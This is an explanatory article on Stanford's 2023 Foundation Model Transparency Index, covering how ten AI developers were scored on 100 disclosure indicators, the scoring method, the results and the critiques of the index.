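# The Foundation Model Transparency Index of October 2023

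## What the index asked, and of whom

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a public scorecard that rates AI companies on how much they disclose about their most important models. Eight researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton released the first edition on 18 October 2023. They scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and gave one point for each yes. The average score was 37. The questions range from the wages of the people who label training data to the countries where customers use the finished model.

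Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since some of these systems handle images or other data, and "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that the models are unfinished. Other people build on a foundation model, and what they build inherits its flaws. For instance, Morgan Stanley's internal chatbot and a fraud-detection tool at the payments company Stripe both run on OpenAI's GPT-4.

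*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses "transparency" to mean what a company tells the public about how it builds, tests and distributes its model. In AI research the word often refers instead to explainability, the attempt to work out why a neural network produced a particular output. The index gives no points for information that a company shares only privately with customers or governments. It gives none for good conduct either, so a developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while one that pays $20 without disclosing it does not.

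A composite index combines many measurable things into one number that represents a broad idea. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, for example, ranks countries by a single figure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The result depends on what the compilers include and how much weight they give it. Bommasani and colleagues concede that this is true of their index too, and that a single score can discard valuable nuance. But anyone can read a single score, and later editions can update it.

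### Why 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many exam results, from the bar exam to a test for sommeliers, but very little information about how the company made the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then tuned it with human feedback. The company declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, or any further details of the architecture, the make-up of the dataset or the training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and promised further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Two years earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had been able to report that GPT-3, an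 earlier model in the series, had 175 billion parameters.

Bommasani and colleagues saw foundation models following a pattern they knew from social media. They hold that platforms' secrecy about how they moderated posts and shared user data contributed to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The platforms were slow to start publishing transparency reports, and the EU later required them in its Digital Services Act. The researchers wanted disclosure to come sooner for foundation models.

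"The Foundation Model Transparency Index" bases its claim that transparency was declining on examples like GPT-4. One year's scores can't show a trend, and the paper says that "little to no evidence" existed about which developers were open about which matters. The 2023 index was meant to supply a baseline.

### The makers and their ties

Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, led the project, and Kevin Klyman, a master's student in international policy there, co-led it. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, advised them. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an announcement from the center's parent institute, Stanford HAI, names the other five team members: Shayne Longpre of MIT, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and Nestor Maslej, Betty Xiong and Daniel Zhang of Stanford. Stanford HAI funded part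 of the work through its Hoffman-Yee grants, and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures funded another part through its AI2050 program. A journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The authors declared their ties to companies. Liang co-founded Together AI, a start-up that works with open models, in 2022 and was still involved with it. Liang had also consulted for Microsoft until May 2023. Kapoor had worked at Meta until 2020. Longpre had been a student researcher at Google and was contributing to Cohere's volunteer research arm.

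The ties closest to the scoring involve BLOOM, an open language model from a research collaboration called BigScience. Two of the eight, Bommasani and Longpre, worked on BLOOM, and the index scored its descendant, BLOOMZ. Both are also among the more than 350 people who wrote the BLOOM paper, which the team often cited as evidence when it scored BLOOMZ. The team published a justification for every score, so outsiders can check BLOOMZ's points one by one.

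### The ten developers

By September 2023 the UK's competition regulator had counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations, with a handful of developers holding most of the market. Bommasani and colleagues picked ten companies using three criteria. They wanted companies that developed the most important models and were established, so that later editions could score them again. They also wanted the ten to differ in how they release models, in what the models take in and put out, and in market position.

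For each company they scored only the flagship model, the one they judged most prominent or capable, guided by the company's own public description.

| Developer | Flagship model | Form of release | Type of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | API | Start-up |
| Amazon | Titan Text | API | Big Tech |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | API | Start-up |
| Cohere | Command | API | Start-up |
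| Google | PaLM 2 | API | Big Tech |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Weights and training data | Start-up |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | No access yet (API planned) | Start-up |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Weights | Big Tech |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | API | Start-up |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Weights and training data | Start-up |

An API lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run and study it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index classifies a developer as open if the public can download its flagship model's weights. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI are open by this definition, and the other seven developers are closed. This simplifies a scale with more levels, and Llama 2 counts as open although Meta withheld its training data.

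The index scored one model per company, so a company's result describes only how it handled that model. OpenAI had released the weights of Whisper, its speech-recognition model, along with many details of how it works, but this did not affect OpenAI's score.

BLOOMZ needs its own explanation, because Hugging Face did not build it alone. The company, which hosts a large online library of models, started and led BigScience, a year-long open collaboration that ended in May 2022. The authors wanted a company they could follow over time, and a finished collaboration can't change its practices. They therefore wrote "Hugging Face" in the text and put the BigScience logo on the charts. (Critics later argued that they should have scored BLOOM itself.)

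The selection also affects how well the average represents the industry. Seven of the ten companies have their headquarters in the United States. The index left out some East Asian developers that its authors considered important enough to include, often because these developers had published too little to be scored. Excluding companies for being too opaque to assess tends to make the industry look more transparent than it is. The preference for companies has the opposite effect, because it leaves out groups such as EleutherAI, a research collective that had released both the weights and the training data of its NeoX model.

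### The 100 indicators

The team drew its indicators from earlier research on documenting AI systems and from public debate, settled the final list with outside researchers, and sorted it into three domains and 23 subdomains. Earlier schemes, such as model cards (short standard fact sheets about a model), relied on developers to fill them in, and many didn't. For the index, the team did the assessment itself.

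| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: what goes into the model | 32 | Data 10, Data Labor 7, Compute 7, Methods 4, Data Access 2, Data Mitigations 2 |
| Model: the model itself | 33 | Risks 7, Model Basics 6, Capabilities 5, Model Mitigations 5, Model Access 3, Limitations 3, Trustworthiness 2, Inference 2 |
| Downstream: release and use | 35 | Distribution 7, Impact 7, Usage Policy 5, Model Behavior Policy 3, User Data Protection 3, Model Updates 3, Feedback 3, User Interface 2, Downstream Documentation 2 |

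Since every indicator carries one point, the size of a subdomain is also its weight. Data counts five times as much as Data Access.

Each indicator has a definition that sets how much a developer must disclose. Among the upstream indicators, "data sources" requires a meaningful list of websites, databases or suppliers, and saying that the data came from the internet does not count. "Compute hardware" requires both the type and the number of chips, to one significant figure (for example, 800 NVIDIA H100s). "Labor protections" covers measures such as protecting the mental health of annotators who have to look at violent material.

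In the model domain, the "model size" indicator requires a parameter count for each component. "Intentional harm evaluation" requires the developer to publish measurements of several misuse risks, such as fraud, disinformation or weapon design, no later than the model's release. For some indicators, a developer earns the point by providing access instead of documents. Releasing the weights, for example, earns the point for "full external model access".

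Among the downstream indicators, "usage policy enforcement" requires the company to explain how it detects and handles forbidden uses. One line reserving the right to close accounts is not enough. For "affected market sectors", the company must disclose what share of the applications built on the model falls in each sector of the economy. Another indicator covers whether users can appeal when the company decides they have broken the rules, an issue social media companies had faced for years.

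Bommasani told Stanford HAI that most of the indicators were "not in contention with competitive interests", because precise questions largely remove the conflict between openness and competition. That is plausible for an appeals process or a change log, but much harder to accept for the indicators on model size, architecture, hardware and training compute. OpenAI withheld all four, partly on competitive grounds.

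The downstream domain was the least conventional choice. Earlier work on AI transparency had concentrated on data and models, and Bommasani and colleagues added release and use because that is where AI affects people most directly. A closed developer that serves its model through an API can see how customers use it, while a developer that has released its weights may not know. The project's launch post, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), acknowledges that many indicators are easier for closed developers for this reason. Bommasani and colleagues respond that open developers can state what they do and don't monitor, and that the services distributing their models could pass usage figures back to them. The main such service for Llama 2 was Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Meta would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to get those figures.

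### How a score was supposed to change anything

Bommasani and colleagues describe two ways the index could bring about change. The first is by influencing the companies. A published ranking shows each developer where it trails its competitors, and gives journalists and the public specific points to press it on. Bommasani and colleagues put particular hope in employees who work on responsible AI. The researchers suspected that some companies were silent on certain matters because nobody there had considered whether to disclose them. A list of 100 questions, with reasons for each, would help those employees argue for disclosure.

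The index could also influence companies through lawmakers, who can borrow its definitions. In June 2023 the European Parliament had adopted its position on the EU's AI Act, which would have required developers to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" called this requirement too vague to comply with and offered its own indicator as a more precise version. It also argued that law might be necessary, because a company that discloses its model's risks while its rivals stay silent may suffer with investors and regulators, so each company waits for the others. A rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage. If that is right, a ranking without a law behind it can change companies' behavior only to a limited extent.

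Both routes depended on repeating the index. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), announced a five-member advisory board for later editions, including the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The next edition gives some support to the first route. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team asked 19 developers to file reports on the 100 indicators. Fourteen did, and scores in each domain rose by 6 to 7 points. Some of the increase reflected real change, as companies used the reports to disclose information they had never published before, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It is hard to tell how much the first ranking contributed, because in 2023 the team had searched for the information itself, and the fourteen were the companies willing to take part. They did not include Cohere and Inflection,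 two of the original ten. The 2024 edition credits the index only "in tandem with other interventions", which seems about right.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, written by the index's own makers, lists the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, among the policy efforts that drew on the 2023 index. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act already contained disclosure duties for foundation models four months before the index appeared, so the index may have refined those duties but did not originate them.

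## How the scores were assigned, and what the companies disputed

The scores cover only what the ten developers had themselves made public by 15 September 2023. Bommasani and colleagues set this limit because they were interested in public accountability and wanted outsiders to be able to repeat the work.

### The search

The team listed each developer's key documents, such as technical reports, usage policies and terms of service, and chose keywords for each indicator. The researchers then ran a Google search for each keyword and model, limited to the developer's website, and read the first ten results. To find out whether OpenAI had disclosed GPT-4's energy use, for example, they searched openai.com for "gpt-4 energy" and "gpt-4 efficien", the second cut short to catch several endings. They stopped looking once they found one piece of evidence that settled whether an indicator was met.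 They used private browser windows so that their search histories wouldn't affect the results, and linked to archived copies of the pages they relied on.

Coverage was uneven, with 16 documents on OpenAI's list and three on Amazon's. The web searches included all of openai.com but only the Titan section of Amazon's site.

Nathan Lambert and three co-authors criticized the search in a 2023 post on EleutherAI's blog. All four had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. They said the BLOOMZ paper names the owner of the model's training hardware, yet BLOOMZ got no point for this, and they concluded that the search had apparently excluded open-access papers. It had not excluded the BLOOMZ paper, which was on the team's list of documents. If the paper does name the owner, the error is harder to excuse because the team had the paper. Lambert and his co-authors rescored BLOOMZ at 85%,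 compared with 53 in the index. They also considered more than ten questions inapplicable to a research model, so scoring errors probably explain only part of the gap.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that the 2023 search may have missed information, which was one reason they asked companies to file their own reports for the next edition. It is hard to say how much the search missed. The average score rose by 21 points in 2024, and about 14 of those points came from information that companies disclosed for the first time. The other 7 could come from newer models, a different set of companies, or facts that were already public in 2023 but that the team had not found.

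### What earned a point

A developer earned a point only if its documentation stated the information outright or pointed explicitly to it. Vague wording did not count, and the scorers did not calculate missing figures themselves. Several developers had published enough for a reader to estimate how much computation their training had taken, but none gave the figure precisely enough, so all ten scored zero on compute usage.

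Developers could generally earn the point for a practice by stating that they did not engage in it. For example, one indicator was "Are the wages for people who perform data labor disclosed?" Data labor included everything from labeling training examples to red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The point was for disclosing wages, however low, so a developer could earn it by stating that it paid these workers nothing. Only Anthropic and Hugging Face earned this point. Hugging Face probably did so by saying that the volunteers who provided data for BLOOMZ were unpaid.

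Many indicators require a number to one significant figure, but the definition of the wages indicator sets no level of detail, and in the published version it breaks off mid-sentence. The 2024 edition kept the same definitions and gives some idea of how much detail a company had to give. Several companies said they paid more than the local minimum wage, and Bommasani and colleagues gave them no point for it.

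Developers almost never said in 2023 that they didn't do something, but in 2024 such statements raised some scores substantially. The average for Data Labor rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three of the 14 developers said they used no data workers from outside their own organizations. The average among the other eleven was 36%. OpenAI's total rose by one point that year. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect GPT-4's output.

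Lambert and co-authors think it unreasonable to penalize researchers for not denying in advance everything someone might ask about. For example, a developer that has received no government inquiries about its model scores zero on that indicator unless it says so. The complaint is fair in the case of BLOOMZ, whose makers had ended their collaboration more than a year before the index appeared. But an outsider can't tell whether a silent company has nothing to report or is withholding something, and if the scorers had guessed for BLOOMZ, they would have had to guess for Amazon too.

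The rule for outright refusals is less clear. In discussing the index's limitations, Bommasani and colleagues write that they gave points to developers who explicitly disclosed that they did not share information about an indicator. Yet OpenAI said it would not share GPT-4's hardware or training compute, and it scored zero on both. At least in this case, the scorers seem to have given credit for saying that a company doesn't do something, but not for refusing to say. That is the more sensible rule, since otherwise a company could have earned a perfect score by explicitly refusing to share information about every indicator.

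### How often the scorers agreed

Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,000 pairs of developer and indicator. For each pair they recorded a 0 or a 1, the source, and a written justification. They agreed 85.2% of the time.

A figure like this can be flattering. Two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they haven't read the documents. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

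κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the scorers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67, which means the scorers got about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This counts as "substantial" on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The kappa and p_o together imply a p_e of about 0.55, the rate at which two people would agree if each said yes at random a third of the time.

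The scorers initially disagreed on about 148 company-indicator pairs, or roughly 15 per company. Sometimes one of them had overlooked a document, and sometimes they read the indicator differently. They discussed each case and agreed on a score. Differences of interpretation were probably the larger problem, because the agreement rate was still only 85.3% in 2024, when the companies supplied the information themselves and there was much less to overlook.

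Lambert and co-authors argue that the results should have shown the disagreements, for example as error bars. They are right that the ranking looks more precise than it is. Meta finished with 54 points and Hugging Face with 53. If the scorers had settled each company's 15 disputed answers by tossing a coin, each total would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the gap between two companies would have one of nearly 3. Discussion surely works better than a coin, but a one-point lead is still too small to take seriously. The 42-point gap between Meta and Amazon is too large to explain this way. Such error bars would not account for mistakes that both scorers made, as may have happened with the owner of BLOOMZ's hardware.

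Other signs also suggest that individual points are unreliable. Bommasani and colleagues write that no company scored the point for measures to deal with copyrighted training data, but their table gives that point to Hugging Face. The table also counts it toward the company's upstream total, so the error is probably in the text. A news story by Anna Tong lists Meta at 53, OpenAI at 47 and Amazon at 11, each one point lower than in the paper.

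### Yes or no

Bommasani and colleagues scored every indicator as 0 or 1. They say this made the work simpler, left less room for personal judgment because each criterion was narrow, and reduced overlap by forcing them to keep each indicator to one topic.

Binary scoring loses information. A company that barely meets the standard gets the same point as one that publishes far more, and a company that falls just short gets the same zero as one that publishes nothing. The team tried to make up for this by splitting complicated topics into several indicators. Lambert and co-authors reply that this indirectly reintroduces degrees of transparency and gives the split topics extra weight. One of their examples is data access, where one indicator covers whether outsiders can query the training data and another covers whether they can get the data directly. Under the team's definitions, direct access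 satisfies both. Only Hugging Face and Stability AI scored on either indicator, and each scored on both, so in 2023 the second indicator gave each company another point without adding information.

When a developer seemed to deserve half a point, the researchers usually rounded up to a full point, and they often gave developers the benefit of the doubt in gray areas. The totals are therefore probably somewhat too high, although Bommasani and colleagues don't estimate by how much. Rounding up also favors companies that publish a lot of partial information, because it doesn't help a company that has published nothing on a topic.

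### The companies' review

The team then sent each company its 100 scores, with sources and justifications, and gave it two business weeks to object. A company could cite only information that was already public on 15 September, so it could not gain points by publishing something new. The team promised to keep the correspondence private.

All ten companies replied, and all but Google and AI21 Labs contested particular scores. Those eight contested 70 scores in total and gained 10 points. According to Bommasani and colleagues, many of the objections came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant. The team tightened some definitions in response and then rechecked all the scores.

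Lambert and co-authors complained that the report did not include how much the scores had changed in this round. The paper gives the averages but not the changes for each company, which matter at the top of the ranking. Meta and Hugging Face both contested scores, and a typical gain was larger than the one point between them, so the review may have decided which of them came first. Bommasani and colleagues published only the same averages in the journal version of February 2025. The promise of privacy explains why they didn't print the companies' arguments, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out how many points each company gained. The team was more open in the 2024 edition, publishing a report for each developer that also shows where the team judged a disclosure insufficient.

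The team had encouraged the companies to respond in public as well. Bommasani would not discuss Amazon's private reply with Lazzaro (2023) for *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, but Amazon objected publicly in Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows*. Meta declined to comment for the Axios article, and OpenAI did not respond.

### Amazon's objection

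Amazon came last with 12 points. Its spokesperson Nathan Strauss told Axios that Titan Text was still in private preview, not yet generally available, and that it was premature to judge the model's transparency.

This is a reasonable answer to many of the questions about release and use. A company can't say much about how many applications depend on a model, or summarize what users think of it, before most customers can use it. The preview also affects some of the questions about the model itself. Under the indicator on evaluating capabilities, for instance, developers have until the model's initial release to publish their results. Amazon scored 6 of 33 points in the model domain and 6 of 35 downstream, and the preview probably accounts for some of the points it lost there.

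The preview status of Amazon's model does much less to explain why Amazon scored 0 of 32 upstream. The model had already been trained, so Amazon knew what data it had used, who had labeled it and how many chips the training had taken, and could have published any of this. AI21 Labs also scored zero upstream, though it already offered its model through an API. The narrow search of Amazon's website doesn't explain the score well either, because Amazon contested some of its scores and could have pointed to any page the team had missed.

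Amazon might reply that companies usually publish their documentation when they launch a product. The next edition, in 2024, gives this some support, because Amazon gained 29 points with a different model, Titan Text Express, while the eight returning developers gained 19 on average. But by then all the developers, including Amazon, were filing their own reports, and Amazon still finished in the bottom two of 14.

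### Why companies stay silent

Companies usually cite competition and safety when they withhold information, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Tech Brew (2025) that rivals might reverse-engineer a company's work from the details it publishes. He said another reason is that documentation takes a lot of time and models change too quickly for it to stay current.

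Bommasani and colleagues also point to legal risk. Courts were already hearing cases about copyrighted training data in 2023, and all ten developers scored zero on the two indicators covering the copyright and license status of their data. These included Stability AI, which had argued openly that American fair use law protects this kind of training. In 2024 data access was the only subdomain in which the average score fell, from 20% to 7%. They attribute the fall to the liability a company may face if its data turns out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse.

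The researchers answer the argument from competition mainly by pointing out that rivals already disclose much of this information. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were each met by at least one developer, so they think such disclosures are unlikely to seriously damage a business. This is less convincing for the 32 upstream indicators, where trade secrets matter most. Of these, 26 were each met by at least one developer, but 13 of the 26 were met only by open developers, including those on the sources of the data, the number of chips and the energy used. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI had already given away their models' weights, so their example is weak evidence of how much the same disclosures would harm OpenAI or Google, which sell access to theirs.

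On safety, Bommasani and colleagues reply that secrecy does not remove the enormous risks that the companies acknowledge. They want outside experts to help weigh those risks against a company's commercial interests. If a company can't publish something, they suggest that it share the information with regulators or with independent auditors who sign non-disclosure agreements. They also ask companies to state publicly which topics they are withholding and why.

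Some of the nondisclosure had little to do with these reasons. In 2024 the team scored AI21 Labs and OpenAI on the same models as before. AI21 Labs, which had contested nothing in 2023, gained 50 points, partly by publishing Jurassic-2's first model card and an estimate of its carbon emissions. Rivals may have had less to learn from the model by then, but the company could evidently have disclosed far more in 2023 than it did. OpenAI, which had announced from the start that it would keep GPT-4's details secret, gained one point.

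## What the scores showed

Meta came first with 54 points out of 100, and Amazon came last with 12. Bommasani and colleagues also reported each company's points in the three domains.

| Developer | Total (of 100) | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 14 | 22 | 18 |
| Hugging Face | 53 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 7 | 20 | 21 |
| Stability AI | 47 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
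| Google | 40 | 6 | 15 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Cohere | 34 | 3 | 16 | 15 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Inflection | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Amazon | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 37 | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 |

Four companies scored well above the average, three (Google, Anthropic and Cohere) came close to it, and three fell well below. At least seven points separate each group from the next, so this grouping is more reliable than Meta's one-point lead over Hugging Face.

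### How the ranking depends on weighting

The three domains have nearly equal weight, and Meta leads only in the model domain. Hugging Face has by far the highest upstream score. OpenAI has the highest downstream score, and Hugging Face ties with Anthropic for fifth in that domain.

Meta's lead over Hugging Face would disappear if each upstream point counted for 15% more. It would also disappear if the 23 subdomains had equal weight, with Hugging Face averaging 57% and Meta 55%. Equal weighting helps Hugging Face because Data Access, where it earned both available points, would count as much as Risks, where it earned none of the seven.

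OpenAI would pass Meta only if each downstream point counted more than three times as much as it does, or each upstream point less than a seventh as much. Without the upstream domain, OpenAI would lead Meta by 41 points to 40.

Meta is among the top three in every domain, and Amazon is last or tied for last in each. These results don't depend on how much each domain counts toward the overall score.

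### Where companies disclosed most and least

On average, companies earned 22.5% of the upstream points, 42.7% of the model points and 44.9% of the downstream points. Upstream scores also varied the most, from 0 to 21, while nine of the ten companies scored between 14 and 21 downstream. A company's rank therefore depended a lot on what it published about its data, workers and computing.

Within the upstream domain, companies averaged 20% on Data and 17% on both Data Labor and Compute. Hugging Face, whose model relied partly on volunteers, earned half of all the Data Labor points, and the other nine companies averaged less than 10%. Bommasani and colleagues find this lack of disclosure troubling because human raters are essential to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of tuning a model toward answers that people prefer. On Compute, Meta and Stability AI each earned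 four of the seven points, and no other company earned more than one.

In the model domain, companies said far more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong. They averaged 62% on Capabilities, 24% on Risks and 26% on Model Mitigations, which covers measures to reduce those risks. Nine companies described their model's capabilities, and six published proper evaluations of them. Six described risks, but only Meta and Google published evaluations of unintentional harms such as bias. Seven described mitigations, and four published tests of whether they worked. Hugging Face had the highest score in the upstream domain but scored zero on both Risks and Model Mitigations.

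Bommasani and colleagues worry that this imbalance could lead customers to trust the models too much. Half of the points behind the 60% average on Limitations came from an indicator on whether outsiders can evaluate the model's limitations, so the average is weaker evidence against the imbalance than it seems. The nine companies that earned that point were the same nine that let outsiders query their models. Only Cohere earned the point for demonstrating a limitation, according to the paper's table, although the paper's introduction gives the number as two.

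On the downstream indicators, companies did best on basic disclosures. They averaged 85% on User Interface, which covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and giving them disclaimers. Every company earned the same two of the three points on User Data Protection. All ten published a list of forbidden uses, but only OpenAI, Stability AI and Anthropic explained how they enforced theirs, and only OpenAI and Inflection described a way to appeal.

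The average score on Impact was 11%. Five companies disclosed some way of monitoring how people used their model, and the three open developers each got a point for the number of applications built on theirs. None of the ten companies earned any of the other five points. Bommasani and colleagues call Impact the lowest-scoring subdomain, but in their table Inference is slightly lower at 10%. Inference has only two indicators, which cover the time and computation a model needs to perform a specified task.

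### What nobody disclosed

Of the 100 indicators, 82 were met by at least one company and 71 by more than one. Hugging Face met six of the 11 that only one company met, including those on the sources of its data and how it decided to release its model. Seven indicators were met by all ten companies, such as stating what kinds of input the model accepts and publishing terms of service. Those seven account for more than half of Amazon's 12 points.

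Nobody met the other 18. Six of these are upstream:

- who created the training data
- the data's copyright status
- its license status
- whether it contains personal information
- how much computation the developer used to build the model
- environmental effects other than carbon emissions

Four are in the model domain:

- evaluations of several kinds of deliberate misuse
- tests of mitigations that outsiders can reproduce
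- tests of mitigations by third parties
- the computation needed to run the model on a specified task

The remaining eight are downstream:

- how outsiders can get access to usage data
- a summary of user feedback
- a summary of government inquiries
- the market sectors affected
- the number of people affected
- reports on usage
- usage by region
- a way for users to seek redress for harm

The upstream list here follows the paper's table. The text of the 2023 paper lists copyright mitigations instead of personal information, and Bommasani and colleagues repeated this in the 2025 journal version. In both versions of the table, Hugging Face has the point for copyright mitigations and no developer has the one for personal information. Both lists contain six indicators, so the count is 18 either way.

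Some of these scores were zero despite partial disclosure. The BigScience collaboration had documented a good deal about who created BLOOM's training data, and researchers had published a detailed study of the model's environmental footprint. Neither the documentation nor the study covered the extra data and training that turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ, so BLOOMZ got no credit for either.

Companies that run their own APIs have less excuse for scoring zero on downstream indicators, since they could have taken at least some usage figures from their own records. Bommasani and colleagues partly blame the industry's youth for the lack of feedback summaries and reports on government inquiries, and note that social media companies also took years to publish them. Foundation model developers changed faster, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports only four indicators that no developer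 met.

### Open and closed developers

Open developers scored higher on average in all three domains. They earned 53% of the upstream points, compared with 9% for closed developers. The gap was smaller in the model domain (51% to 39%) and smallest downstream (49% to 43%). Overall, the three open developers averaged 51 points and the seven closed developers averaged 31. The upstream domain accounted for 14 points of that 20-point difference.

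The upstream gap is large by any measure. The model gap depends on a few low scorers, and it shrinks to three percentage points, 48% against 45%, when comparing medians instead of averages.

Open developers led closed ones by only 2.3 points on the downstream indicators, though even that was surprising because closed developers can track use more easily. One of those points comes from a generous scoring decision. All three open developers earned the indicator on the number of downstream applications because Hugging Face's website lists some of the applications that use their models, which the researchers themselves call a poor proxy. Leaving out Amazon, whose model was still in private preview, also raises the closed average from 43% to 47%. Bommasani and colleagues take the result as evidence against the idea that open developers will be less transparent about use, but *How Transparent Are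 Foundation Model Developers?* gives the better reading, finding "no substantive difference" on indicators about downstream use.

Closed developers did better in seven subdomains, including Risks, Model Mitigations, Trustworthiness and Usage Policy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some closed developers have more resources or stronger incentives to work on these matters, and that many sell products built on their models, whose customers can press them for information. The open developers led in 15 subdomains and tied in one. (The paper's summary gives 17, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

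The researchers warn against concluding that open developers in general are more transparent, because the index covers only some of the best-resourced companies of each type. The warning is well justified, since only three of the developers were open, and especially since one of those owes its score to a research collaboration that had already ended. Some critics think the comparison still understates the difference between open and closed developers, because releasing weights and data earns so few points.

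### Which companies disclosed alike

Two companies can have similar totals and still disclose quite different things. To compare them indicator by indicator, Bommasani and colleagues used an agreement rate, known in statistics as the simple matching coefficient:

agreement rate = (indicators both companies met + indicators neither met) / 100

A rate of 1 means two companies had the same score on every indicator. The highest rate was 0.87, between Cohere and AI21 Labs. The lowest was 0.54, between Hugging Face and Inflection, according to the tables.

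The measure counts an indicator that neither company met as a match, so companies that disclose little appear similar. Inflection and Amazon had a rate of 0.85, but they met only nine of the same indicators, and their other 76 matches were indicators that neither met. Hugging Face and Stability AI had a lower rate, 0.80, but met 40 of the same indicators. That similarity is more meaningful, and it fits with their being the only two companies to release both weights and training data.

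OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 80 indicators, as did Google and Anthropic. OpenAI met every downstream indicator that Anthropic met, plus five more. Bommasani and colleagues point out that all three companies were founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group announced in July 2023, but membership probably explains little of the agreement. In the paper's tables, OpenAI and Google agreed on 76 indicators, while Google and Meta, which was not a founding member, agreed on 78.

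### What 37 out of 100 means

An average of 37 means the typical company had publicly and explicitly answered a little over a third of the questions the team chose to ask. It doesn't mean the public knew 37% of what there was to know about these models. Some points were very easy to earn, and without the seven indicators that every company met, the average falls to 32%. The index also doesn't measure how safe a model is or how well a company behaves.

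The index has no pass mark. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the project's results page, states that no major developer is "close to providing adequate transparency", but that is the researchers' judgment and doesn't follow from the scores alone. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that companies should not treat Meta's 54 as the goal and should aim for 80, 90 or possibly 100. A company that matched the best-scoring developer on each indicator would have scored 82. IBM later scored 95 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, though on a revised set of indicators.

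Bommasani and colleagues mainly advise developers to adopt disclosure practices that their competitors already follow. They want deployers, such as cloud providers and businesses that license the models, to use their bargaining power to demand more information, by contract if necessary. They argue that lawmakers should make transparency a priority and specify what companies must disclose, focusing on the least transparent areas, such as data labor and impact.

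## Whether the index measures transparency

Eight days after the index came out, Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the index really measures how well companies document commercial products. Lambert wrote the critique with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. All four had ties to BLOOMZ, and they later revised the version on EleutherAI's blog. Biderman had co-written a paper with Bommasani on governing the data behind BLOOM, and Bommasani and colleagues thank her for discussions that informed the index.

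Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith". Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent if outsiders can get the model, the data and the evaluation procedures, and so check the work. Bommasani and colleagues use the word for what a company tells the public. Part of the dispute comes from these different definitions, but readers can settle several of the specific complaints by checking the published scores.

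### Points for saying very little

The critics' best example is GPT-4. It met five of the ten indicators in the Methods and Model Basics subdomains, half of those in each, although the critics thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

| Subdomain | Met by GPT-4 | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Training stages; objective of each stage | Software frameworks; other dependencies |
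| Model Basics | Type of input; type of output; key information in one document | Components; size; architecture |

OpenAI earned two of the five points for stating that GPT-4 takes in text and images and puts out text, which any customer would know. It earned another for gathering key information in a single document. The two Methods points are presumably for saying that it trained GPT-4 to predict text and then tuned it with human feedback, which was true of most chatbots at the time. None of this would help an outsider rebuild GPT-4 or check a claim about it, so the critics are right about these five points.

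The four critics go too far when they say that an index built for researchers would give GPT-4 zero. OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-4's capabilities that outsiders could reproduce, and researchers value those. The scorers also weren't always lenient. They gave GPT-4 no point for architecture, although OpenAI had said that the model is a Transformer and the indicator accepts incomplete descriptions. In their revised critique, the four allow that OpenAI's disclosures would be slightly more useful to regulators than to researchers, but still far less useful than a score of 48 suggests.

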